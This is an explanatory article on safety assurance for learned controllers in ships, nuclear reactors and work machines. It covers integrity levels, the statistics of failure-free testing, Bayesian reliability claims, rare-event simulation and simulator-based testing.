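# Safety assurance for AI that controls ships, power plants and machinery

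## What AI controls, and what safety assurance must show

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that other people can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for railway signals, chemical plants, aircraft and reactors, and for most of that time someone had specified the equipment's behaviour beforehand as logic or equations. A learned component is a part of a control system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or from trial and error, instead of from rules that engineers wrote. Researchers have worked on learned reactor controllers since at least the 1990s. As of 2026, learned components also detect people around factory robots and, in research systems, forecast where leaking hydrogen will drift. An error in such a component can turn a rudder the wrong way or leave a brake off, so someone has to decide beforehand what kind of evidence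 is needed and how much is enough.

### The control loop in three machines

Almost every automatic controller runs in a loop. Sensors measure the equipment and its surroundings. Software turns the readings into an estimate of the situation, a decision rule picks an action, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a brake) carries it out. The equipment responds, the sensors register the response, and the loop starts again. Because each action changes the next readings, a small error can compound over many passes. Errors cannot compound this way when engineers score a component on a fixed file of recorded examples.

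A ship's collision-avoidance system uses radar and position reports to locate other vessels. It estimates their courses, decides whether to turn or slow down, and sends orders to the rudder and engine. The hull responds slowly while wind and current push on it. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) simulates this control loop with separate models for the hull, machinery, rudder, wind and surface current. It includes them all because subsystems that each work correctly can still cause a failure when they interact. For example, a turn that would otherwise clear another ship comfortably may not clear it if the rudder moves more slowly than the program assumes.

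A reactor that follows demand on the grid (load-following) is a slower case. Designers built most nuclear plants for constant output. After a change of power, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up or burns away over hours and can tilt the power towards the top or the bottom of the core. Operators correct this by adding boron, which also absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water, or by diluting it. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, computed these injections automatically for a simulated pressurised water reactor. Their controller receives the iodine, xenon and boron concentrations, the coolant's enthalpy, the control rod position, the power in six slices of the core, and the turbine's demand for the next 30 minutes. (In a real plant the xenon figure would itself be an estimate.) Its job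 is to keep the axial offset, a measure of the tilt, near a reference value. With P₁ to P₆ for the power in the six slices,

AO = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ − P₄ − P₅ − P₆) / (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅ + P₆),

and the deviation from the reference may never exceed 5%.

The last example is a mobile work machine that must stop for people. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes one for orchards. Cameras and lidar (laser ranging) scan the row, software looks for pedestrians in the data, and a separate safety controller uses the result to trigger the emergency stop. The detection channels can also check one another. If one finds a person within 4 m and another finds no high-visibility vest, the disagreement could itself trigger a stop. Deciding whether to stop is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in estimating whether a person is there. In the reactor simulation, by contrast,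 the controller is given the state of the core, and the hard part is choosing the injection.

### Advice, optimisation within limits, direct control

In the most cautious arrangement, a learned component only advises. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents such a system for bunkering, the transfer of hydrogen fuel to a ship. After a leak, one model estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings and another forecasts gas concentrations over the next time steps, with confidence bounds. Operators see the forecast and may act on it. If they do nothing, a conventional emergency shutdown still triggers when the gas reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4% hydrogen in air. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025)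 describes similar caution in the nuclear industry, which uses machine learning for diagnostics and document processing but not to operate equipment.

At the next level of control, the learned component shapes the action but another component makes the final decision. The reactor group's conventional controller uses model predictive control, which simulates the plant 30 minutes ahead, searches for the injections that keep the tilt smallest without breaking the limit, and repeats the search as time moves on. One search can take up to a minute, which is the full length of a control step, so the group trained a neural network to imitate the controller, using about 80,000 examples from some 260 simulated runs of 48 hours each. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) reports 1,000 test runs for each of four network designs. Acting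 alone, the networks broke the limit in 2.2% to 7.8% of runs, depending on the design. When the network only supplied a starting guess and the optimiser finished the search, three designs never broke the limit and the fourth did in 0.4% of runs. However, this arrangement cut computing time by only about 15%, while the networks acting alone cut it by a factor of about 17.

In direct control, a learned model's output goes straight to the actuator. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to write control-rod commands, which a reactor simulator then carried out. The model brought the power to within 1% of the target in 6% of runs when trained on 1,000 scenarios, and in 92% when trained on 100,000. Each run was a single simulated manoeuvre without sensor faults or abnormal conditions. Lee and colleagues present the model as a possible part of a larger protected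 system and state that it is not a safety solution by itself.

The label "autonomous" doesn't show whether a product uses machine learning, so it is more useful to ask which part of an "AI-controlled" asset's control loop, if any, engineers fitted to data. Much of the equipment sold as autonomous has no learned components and runs on methods like model predictive control, an ordinary form of numerical optimisation widely used in industry. Even the orchard machine has a stop rule that an assessor can read. It stops if more than a set number of measured points fall inside a set volume.

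### Hazards, failures and integrity levels

Safety engineers give a few everyday words fixed meanings. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, 2024) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury. A failure is the event in which an item becomes unable to perform a required function. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one. A learned detector often makes errors that do not lead to a failure. For example, it may miss a kneeling worker in one camera image and find him in the next. The miss is an error, but the stop function has not failed if the machine still stops in time.

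A safety function is meant to protect against a specific hazardous event by bringing the equipment to a safe state or keeping it there. Emergency stops and reactor trips are safety functions, but a load-following controller is not, as long as a separate system shuts down the reactor when it exceeds its limits.

How often a safety function may fail dangerously depends on the consequences of the failure. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s general standard for electronic safety systems, sets limits at four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the hourly bands as railways use them, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds the standard's per-use limits for functions that rarely have to act. The third column below is calculated from the hourly limit.

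| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Worst case in continuous operation | Upper limit per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in 11 years | 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in 114 years | 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in 1,140 years | 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in 11,400 years | 10⁻⁴ |

As *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues, a learned component must meet the same safety target as a conventional one, because the analysis that sets the target treats the control system as a black box and considers only the consequences of its misbehaviour.

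A safety rating can cover one component without covering the whole safety function. The orchard machine's safety controller is rated SIL 3 and performance level e, the highest level on a parallel scale from a to e that machine builders also use (*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out the terms). That rating covers only the controller, which receives the detections. If every detection channel misses a person, the controller has nothing to act on, however reliable its circuits are. Under a note in the draft third edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), engineers may apply the standard to one part of a safety function, but doing so does not give that part a final SIL.

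### Three places for AI, and three kinds of evidence

ISO/IEC distinguish three roles for AI: it can be part of a safety function, control equipment that is guarded by a non-AI safety function, or serve as a tool for designing safety functions. Whoever writes the safety case (the structured argument that the system is safe enough) has to settle early which role applies, because the role determines what the safety case must prove.

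The learned person detector is part of a safety function. So is the monitor in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), where a neural network estimates how much of the space around a factory robot is occupied. The robot stops if the estimate exceeds 0.1% in the inner zone, and slows to 70% of its speed if it exceeds 0.1% only in the outer zone. The developers ran the system in a working factory but still call it a research prototype that has not been certified. The evidence for a network used this way must show that it fails dangerously no more often than the required safety integrity level (SIL) permits. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the SIL 2 limit is equivalent to one dangerous failure in 36 billion images. This comparison is rough, because a single missed image seldom matters and misses tend to come in runs, but a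 99.9% score on a benchmark of still images cannot demonstrate a failure rate anywhere near that low.

When a learned controller has a conventional guard around it, most of the safety assurance depends on the guard. The guard must detect danger early enough, have the authority to override the controller, and share no cause of failure with it. The controller's record still matters because it determines how often the guard has to act. If the guard fails once in a thousand demands, independently of the controller, then a controller that strays into danger once a year will cause harm about once in a thousand years, while a new version that strays twice a week will cause harm about once in ten.

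The bunkering design relies on separation of this kind, although its AI only advises. TR 5469 also grades uses of AI on six levels, from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where it has no effect on the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues place their design at D. Their argument is sound for the shutdown logic but weaker for the measurements, because the forecast and the shutdown use the same sensors, and a sensor that reads low would cause errors in both.

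A guard also needs a safe state to put the system in. A work machine can stop and a reactor can trip, but a ship in traffic has no equally simple safe state, because it takes a long time to stop and other ships can still hit it once it has. Guards are therefore harder to use at sea, and safety depends more on the collision-avoidance system.

AI used as a design tool does not control the asset itself. TR 5469 already includes design and development in this role. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for a planned set of requirements that uses the same three roles, adds the verification of safety functions. The ship study would fall here because testers use its learned agent to steer the other vessels and try to provoke a collision. Such a tool does harm by missing something, which leaves people too confident in the ship. Assessors can check any collision it finds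 by running the scenario again, without trusting the tool. If it finds none, they need separate evidence of how well it searches.

### Testing, verification and validation

None of these claims means much without stated conditions of use. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, a term from automated driving. For the ship, the domain would cover traffic density, sea state, visibility and speed; for the reactor, the range of power and how fast it may change; and for the work machine, light, slope, dust and whether people wear vests. A scenario is one starting situation, inside or outside the domain, together with how the surroundings behave over time. For example, a ferry might cross from starboard and slow down halfway, or demand might rise steeply in the morning after a night at low power.

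Sitorus and colleagues distinguish testing from verification in symbols. Let M be a model of the system, P the set of its possible parameter values, I the set of possible inputs over time, and Ψ the requirement. Let Φ(M, p, i) be the behaviour that follows from parameters p and input i. Testing checks whether Φ(M, p, i) satisfies Ψ for a finite selection of pairs (p, i). Verification, in this strict sense, proves that it does for every p in P and every i in I. Industrial standards use the word more loosely, for any documented check of a development step against its requirements. The reactor network takes 52 numbers as input, so even with only ten possible values for each, there are 10⁵² combinations, far too many to test.

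Even a complete proof covers only the model and the requirement as written. Validation checks whether the system is safe where and how it is actually used, including whether the requirement was the right one. For example, a detector could be proven to stop a machine for every upright adult and still let it run over a man bending to pick up fruit. Sitorus and colleagues follow a usage in which safety validation includes finding a scenario where the system violates the requirement, finding the most likely such scenario, and estimating the probability of a violation.

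### Where learned components strain the older methods

Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of flaws that are there from the start, and it fails every time the same circumstances recur. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 acknowledges that nobody can in general put a probability on these systematic failures. It instead allows a developer who meets all its requirements to claim that a function achieves its failure target, based on industry's experience and judgement about which practices keep flaws out.

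A disciplined development process controls much less of the result when a component is learned. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. In the rod-control experiment, Lee and colleagues trained their model on a balanced mixture of four families of rod movements, but in operation it used single-bank movements, which shift one group of rods, 95% of the time. That may be sensible, but nobody had specified it, and the developers learned of it by observing the model.

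Safety standards have taken a cautious approach to AI, with good reason. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that railways do not currently use AI where the higher integrity levels apply. As interpreted in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the published edition of IEC 61508 recommends against AI from SIL 2 upwards. The draft third edition partly relaxes this position. It covers AI software that existing techniques can fully handle (class I), and software they can handle only in part (class II) if developers also meet TS 22440, a companion specification that was still in development in late 2026. For software that existing techniques cannot handle (class III), the draft applies integrity levels only to the hardware that runs it. The new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

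ISO/IEC list the lack of a specification first among the problems of checking learned components. Testers can compare each output of ordinary software against a specification document. No one can write down whether every possible array of pixels shows a person, so the training examples stand in for the specification, though they cover only some cases. The reactor network does have a right answer for every input, supplied by the conventional controller, but matching that answer more closely did not always make the network safer. Of the four designs, the one that imitated the conventional controller most closely and ran at the lowest cost broke the limit in 4.7% of runs, while a slightly less faithful one broke it in 2.2%. Beja-Battais and colleagues conclude that the average error can fall while the property that matters gets worse.

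ISO/IEC warn that training can steer a model away from rare but real behaviour as common cases accumulate in the data. This is a problem for physical equipment because safety functions often exist to handle rare conditions, such as a sensor icing over, an unusual run of demand or a child in an orchard.

Retraining a network may change its response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the new data, whereas a programmer who changes one line of a rule can usually say which behaviour the change affects. As a routine step, the reactor group ran each network, collected the conventional controller's answers in the situations the network got into, and trained again on about 115,000 examples instead of 80,000. In the longer of their two papers, Beja-Battais and colleagues also trained every design from 20 different random starting points. This is good practice for comparing designs, but the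 plant would run only one of those networks, and test results apply only to the network tested. Similarly, an operator who retrains a person detector on last season's near misses may well improve it, but the new version is unchecked until someone repeats the tests.

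## How much failure-free testing proves

How many tests a new version needs depends on how rare its failures have to be. Suppose it passes every test. Let p be the probability that it fails in one trial, for example one encounter between the ship and another vessel. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, a clean record is good evidence against a failure probability as high as p, because a system that bad would rarely have produced it. So a claim that the failure probability is below p, at 95% confidence, requires

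(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. The required number of trials is therefore about 3/p, and a clean record of n trials puts p below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (For p = 5% the exact formula gives 59 runs, a number that comes up again in uncertainty analysis.)

For the ship, suppose the claim is that collision avoidance fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. The formula then requires 29,956 encounters without a failure. A ferry with ten encounters a day would take more than eight years to reach that number.

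For functions that work continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. The limit for SIL 3 is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, so testing a work machine's stop function to that level takes 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. A thousand machines running day and night would finish in about three and a half years, provided they all ran the same software and nobody updated it during the test.

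Permitting failures makes the test longer. The ship's test takes about 47,000 encounters if it permits one failure and about 63,000 if it permits two. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. One that fails once in 100,000 encounters is ten times better than the claim, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000. To pass 95% of the time, a system would have to be about 58 times better than the claim.

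The bound holds only if the trials are independent, the tests contain each kind of condition as often as real use does, the system stays the same throughout, and the testers notice every failure. Independence is easy to get wrong, because encounters on one foggy afternoon share weather, traffic and radar settings. In the extreme case, where a voyage's conditions determine the result of every encounter on it, 30,000 encounters on 300 voyages amount to only 300 trials and support a bound of one in 100.

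### Why testing alone runs out

In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applied this arithmetic to the failure rates required of aircraft systems, around 10⁻⁹ an hour. The paper considers flight software that processes ten inputs a second. If each input has the same probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For this probability to stay below 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, p must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Software with that p would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so a test of one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

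Developers usually repair a program when it fails, so Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system (*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993). Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure less than quadrupled.

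Testing is more practical for systems that seldom have to act. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years. A reactor trip system is closer to this case than a flight computer is. Butler and Finelli warn, though, that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone also has to check whether each answer was right.

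Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian inference to work out how much confidence t₀ hours without a failure should give. The method starts from a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate (the prior) and updates it with the test results. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, the probability that it will run another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

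Some readers took the paper to set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote it, reject that reading in a 2011 article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, arguing that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect about it. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt then becomes whether to trust the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result is correct.

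Requirements meanwhile became stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10⁷, and the one proposed for the UK's EPR reactor on at most one in 10⁹. By the rule of three, demonstrating the latter would take three billion demands without a failure. IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, most strongly for validation at SIL 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

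### What earlier evidence can add

A tester rarely starts from complete ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini's general formula has room for earlier evidence. With prior parameters a and b, the probability of surviving t more hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

When a = 1, b has the same effect as b hours of failure-free running before the test began. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants a median time to failure of a million hours must start with b = 999,000. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior, which someone has to justify.

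A good development process justifies less confidence than one might expect. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, an observer with no other information should give the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, or about 95% after 20 successes. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but they expect the gain to be small compared with a gap of several orders of magnitude. The gain is even smaller if the kinds of evidence share a weakness. For example, if a simulated hull turns more easily than the real one, the developer's earlier runs and the assessor's new ones both overstate safety, and combining them counts the same error twice.

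There is also the problem of choosing a prior at all, since few assessors can defend a complete distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference they state only the parts they can defend, and then use the least favourable prior that fits. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example. Before testing, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails on at most one in 10,000. The worst case puts the 75% exactly at one in 100,000 and the other 25% just above one in 10,000. With θ for the prior confidence, ε for the better failure probability and b now standing for the claimed bound, confidence after n clean demands is at least

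θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This method reaches 95% confidence after about 20,500 demands, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure bound. An assessor who started with 30% confidence instead of 75% would need about 42,000 demands, so the method can require more testing than the zero-failure bound does.

Conservative assumptions about the prior can greatly increase the amount of testing required. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the prior assigns to three ranges of values, and assume the worst within each range. Reaching the same 99% now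 takes between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where they draw the boundaries. The figure of 4,602 relies on a detailed shape for the prior that the assessor may have no evidence for.

Both calculations treat the demands as independent. Salako and Zhao instead let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous demand failed, so results can cluster. A clean record still raises the assessor's confidence at first. Past a certain length, more clean results lower it, because unusually easy tests or a checking program that missed failures would also produce an extremely long clean record.

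If the system is simple enough that it may contain no faults, as some reactor protection systems are, confidence rises towards a ceiling instead of falling. The ceiling is θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ), where θ is now the prior probability of no faults and φ is the prior probability that failures cluster. An assessor who is 70% sure that the protection system has no faults, and who gives clustering a 10% chance, can never be more than 87.5% confident, however long the test. Nobody can plausibly claim that a learned person detector has a large chance of containing no faults, so even a small suspicion of clustering means that confidence in the detector eventually falls as clean results accumulate.

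Assessors would also like to reuse a failure-free record when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a road-vehicle example that assumes adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. On that basis, the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The example also assumes that the software stays the same, so it doesn't show how much of the record would count for a retrained network.

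The record also needs to separate missed hazards from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a log that counts both together as failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively. For the orchard machine, the log needs to show whether it failed to stop for a person or stopped needlessly for a branch.

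Flight tests before certification might supply only 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more in its lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) therefore proposes seeking confidence only for the first six months, when the fleet is small. If those months pass without failure, that record supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet. This limits how many people are exposed while evidence is limited, although the first passengers still fly when it is weakest.

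### Independent layers of protection

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest designing the system around the software so that no single program needs an extremely low failure rate. British nuclear guidance at the time never assumed that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk.

Suppose a work machine's learned controller heads into danger once in 1,000 hours, and a separate stop system fails on one demand in 10,000. If they fail independently, harm occurs at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ an hour. Supporting these two figures takes about 3,000 failure-free hours for the controller and 30,000 failure-free demands for the stop system. Both tests are feasible, but supporting the combined rate by testing the complete machine would take about 30 million failure-free hours, which is not.

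Suppose that 1% of the controller's dangerous errors have a cause that also disables the stop system, such as low sun or dust on a shared lens. Harm then occurs about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often as if the two systems failed independently. Engineers would need to observe about 30,000 controller errors without one failure to stop to show that shared causes account for fewer than one error in 10,000. At one error per 1,000 hours, this takes 30 million hours, the same test that the separate layers were supposed to avoid. Testers can shorten it by provoking errors, but only from causes they have thought of.

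Butler and Finelli make the same point about software in which three separately written programs vote on each action. Suppose each program runs once a second and fails on one execution in a million. The probability that two programs fail together within an hour and outvote the third is about 10⁻⁸ if failures are independent, but could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² if they are not. Testing is a poor way to narrow that range. If each program failed once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, even though they would be about a thousand times as frequent as independence implies.

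Experiments at less demanding failure rates did find joint failures. Butler and Finelli cite one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even when programmers work separately. Some inputs are harder than others, and one version's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so other versions are more likely to fail on it too. A later review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, still finds clear evidence that diverse versions are somewhat more reliable than a single one. Two networks trained on the same images of orchard workers are also likely to share hard cases, such as a person half hidden by leaves. There is a much stronger argument for independence when the second safeguard is a stop that works on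 a different principle, such as a bumper that cuts the power on contact, although it has its own limits at speed.

### Estimating rare failures in simulation

Simulators offer far more trials than the real asset, and they make it possible to estimate a failure probability instead of only bounding it. Sitorus and colleagues define this probability as the expected share of runs that violate the requirement when conditions follow an assumed distribution, the disturbance model. (Adaptive stress testing, their own method, searches for likely failures and does not by itself give this share.)

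The plainest estimate comes from drawing N random sets of conditions, running each, and dividing the number of failures by N. Its standard error, relative to the true probability p, is

√((1 − p) / (pN)).

Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% takes about 10⁸ simulated runs, enough to expect 100 failures. At one second per run, that is more than three years of computing on one processor.

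If the 1,000 runs in the 2026 reactor simulations by Beja-Battais and colleagues were independent random draws, they estimate the failure probabilities of the networks acting alone to within about 10% to 20%. When the optimiser finished the search, one design still broke the power-tilt limit in about four runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 1% for its failure probability. For the three designs with no violations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%. At that rate, a plant that went through one such run a day could still break the limit about once a year. Supporting a claim of a one-in-a-million failure probability would take three million runs without a violation.

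Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by testing dangerous conditions more often than they are assumed to occur, then correcting for the difference. Let f(x) be the assumed probability density of conditions x, and g(x) the density the testers draw from. Each failed run counts as w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and each safe run counts as zero. The average over all N runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, as long as g(x) is above zero for every condition in which the system can fail.

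Take a ship that fails only in extreme gusts. Measure gust strength on a scale where it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let failure begin at 4.75, a level that gusts exceed about once in a million. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Draw gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, so that about half of them cause a failure.
2. Run the simulator for each gust and record whether the ship fails.
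3. Give each failure the weight e^(11.28 − 4.75x). A gust of exactly 4.75 counts as about 0.000013 of a failure.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

About 540 runs now achieve the 10% error that required 10⁸ runs with plain sampling. This example is unusually easy because the testers know where failure begins. With dozens of interacting conditions, finding a good sampling distribution g takes most of the effort, and a poor one can give a few runs such large weights that they dominate the estimate.

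Subset simulation needs no such knowledge in advance, but it does need a measure of how close each run came to failure. For the ship this could be the smallest distance to another vessel, with a collision as the failure. The method breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones:

1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and rank them by smallest distance.
2. Keep the closest 100. The largest distance among them becomes the first threshold, which about 10% of scenarios pass.
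3. Make small random changes to the kept scenarios. Accept or reject each change so that scenarios keep their assumed relative frequencies, and reject any change that takes the distance back above the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 scenarios again.
4. Rank these, set a closer threshold, and repeat until at least 10% of the scenarios end in a collision.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

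Six stages, each with a probability of 10%, give a probability of 10⁻⁶ and take about 5,500 runs in total. The relative error is at least 23%, and usually larger because scenarios descended from the same parent resemble one another. Reducing the error to 10% takes at least about 30,000 runs, which is still far fewer than 10⁸.

Both methods can give a precise answer that is badly wrong. Suppose the ship in the gust example also fails in strong gusts from the opposite side, below −4.5, which occur 3.4 times in a million. Draws centred on 4.75 will practically never include one. The estimate stays near one in a million with a small calculated error, while the true figure is 4.4 in a million. In subset simulation, the same thing happens when a dangerous scenario looks safe in the early stages. If a detector drops another ship from its list when two radar echoes merge, a tiny change in course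 may turn a pass at a comfortable distance into a collision. The early stages will probably have discarded the scenarios most similar to the collision, since the ships in them passed far apart. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that digital systems can respond abruptly to particular combinations of inputs, without the gradual increase in stress that lets engineers anticipate a mechanical failure.

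An error in the assumed frequencies affects every method in this group, including plain sampling, and more runs do not reduce it. If the real gusts had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, they would exceed 4.75 almost eight times as often. Data from ordinary weather may not show which value is right, and the normal curve may not hold that far from the average. The accuracy of a simulated failure rate of one in a million therefore depends on measurements of rare weather as much as on the number of runs.

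## Simulators and how they are checked against the real asset

A simulated failure rate also depends on whether the simulated ship turns, slows and drifts like the real one. Validating a simulator for a stated use means checking its predictions against measurements of the real asset.

A simulator for safety assurance needs models of the asset's physics, sensors, actuators and surroundings, as well as the control software, either the real program or a copy. For the ship, this means a hull that responds to rudder, propeller, wind and current; a radar that sometimes loses an echo; a steering gear with limited speed; other vessels; and the collision-avoidance program. Leaving out a part limits what the tests can cover. For example, a simulator that gives the program the true position of every ship can test the program's decisions, but not its behaviour when two radar echoes merge.

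The parts of a simulator also have to be consistent with one another. *Modularized simulation to manage complex systems throughout the lifetime* (Eisinger, Rostock and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same wind pushes the hull, swings the load on a deck crane and reaches the control system as a noisy sensor reading. If each model simulates its own wind, the controller corrects for gusts that never hit the hull.

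### From software to real equipment

The cheapest tests run entirely in software on ordinary computers. Testers can repeat a run exactly, or change one detail and run it again, thousands of times overnight. Using the actual control program instead of a simplified copy (software-in-the-loop testing) also exposes coding errors. But these tests can miss delays, because the simulation can pause while the reactor's optimiser finishes a slow search. In a real plant, the xenon keeps changing during the search.

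In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real control computer to a simulator that runs in real time and produces the electrical signals and network messages that the sensors would send. The test therefore includes the real processor, its wiring and its delays. Engineers can also unplug a cable or freeze a sensor reading, which would be dangerous on a moving machine. For a work machine, they could make a simulated person step out and time how long the real stop relay takes to open. The brakes and the ground are still models, so the test can't show whether the brakes would hold the machine on wet grass. Because the simulator runs in real time, a thousand half-hour ship encounters take three weeks on one test bench.

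Mixed-reality testing puts the real asset in its real environment and simulates only the dangerous part. Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel (2025), in *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, tested a market-ready steering system with collision avoidance this way, knowing only its inputs and outputs. The system steered a real boat, whose sensors updated a digital copy of the boat in a traffic simulation. The simulation sent back radar tracks and position reports for a simulated ship. Data took about 273 milliseconds to reach the simulation. The digital copy was on average 0.34 m from the boat's true position, and within 2.4 m of it 95% of the time.

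The test was a head-on meeting with a simulated ship, in which the collision regulations require each vessel to make a clear turn to starboard. The system turned away, headed back to its route while the other ship was still in the way, then turned again and made a full circle. When the simulated ship also gave way, the boat made two full circles. Piotrowski and colleagues concluded that the system did not meet the regulations. With a real ship ahead, the crew would probably have had to take over before most of these turns. The crew had to end one run early because the boat was approaching harbour structures, which the system was not built to avoid.

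The simulation supplied finished radar tracks instead of raw echoes, so the test covered the system's decisions and the boat's real response to the water, but not detection. The simulated ship also overshot its waypoints and drifted off its planned route.

### Joining models from several suppliers

The makers of a ship's engine, steering gear and collision-avoidance program often have their own models, in different software, and would rather not reveal how they work. Co-simulation lets engineers run these models together without opening them. Sadjina, Skjong and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed Co-Simulation of Maritime Systems and Operations*, write the exchange between the models as

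u(tᵢ) = L y(tᵢ).

Here y lists the outputs of all the models at a communication point tᵢ, u lists their inputs, and the matrix L records which output feeds which input. Suppose the controller converts a heading into a rudder order, the steering gear converts the order into a rudder angle, and the hull converts the angle into a new heading. With the models in that order,

u₁ = y₃, u₂ = y₁, u₃ = y₂,

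so each row of L contains a single 1 and two zeros.

Each model runs alone between communication points. In the simplest scheme, which industry uses often, it treats its inputs as constant until the next exchange. Suppose the points are one second apart and the models run in parallel. The heading at second 0 produces a rudder order at second 1, the order produces a new rudder angle at second 2, and the hull starts to respond only then. This two-second delay is an artefact of the coupling, and a ship moving at 7 m/s covers 14 m in that time.

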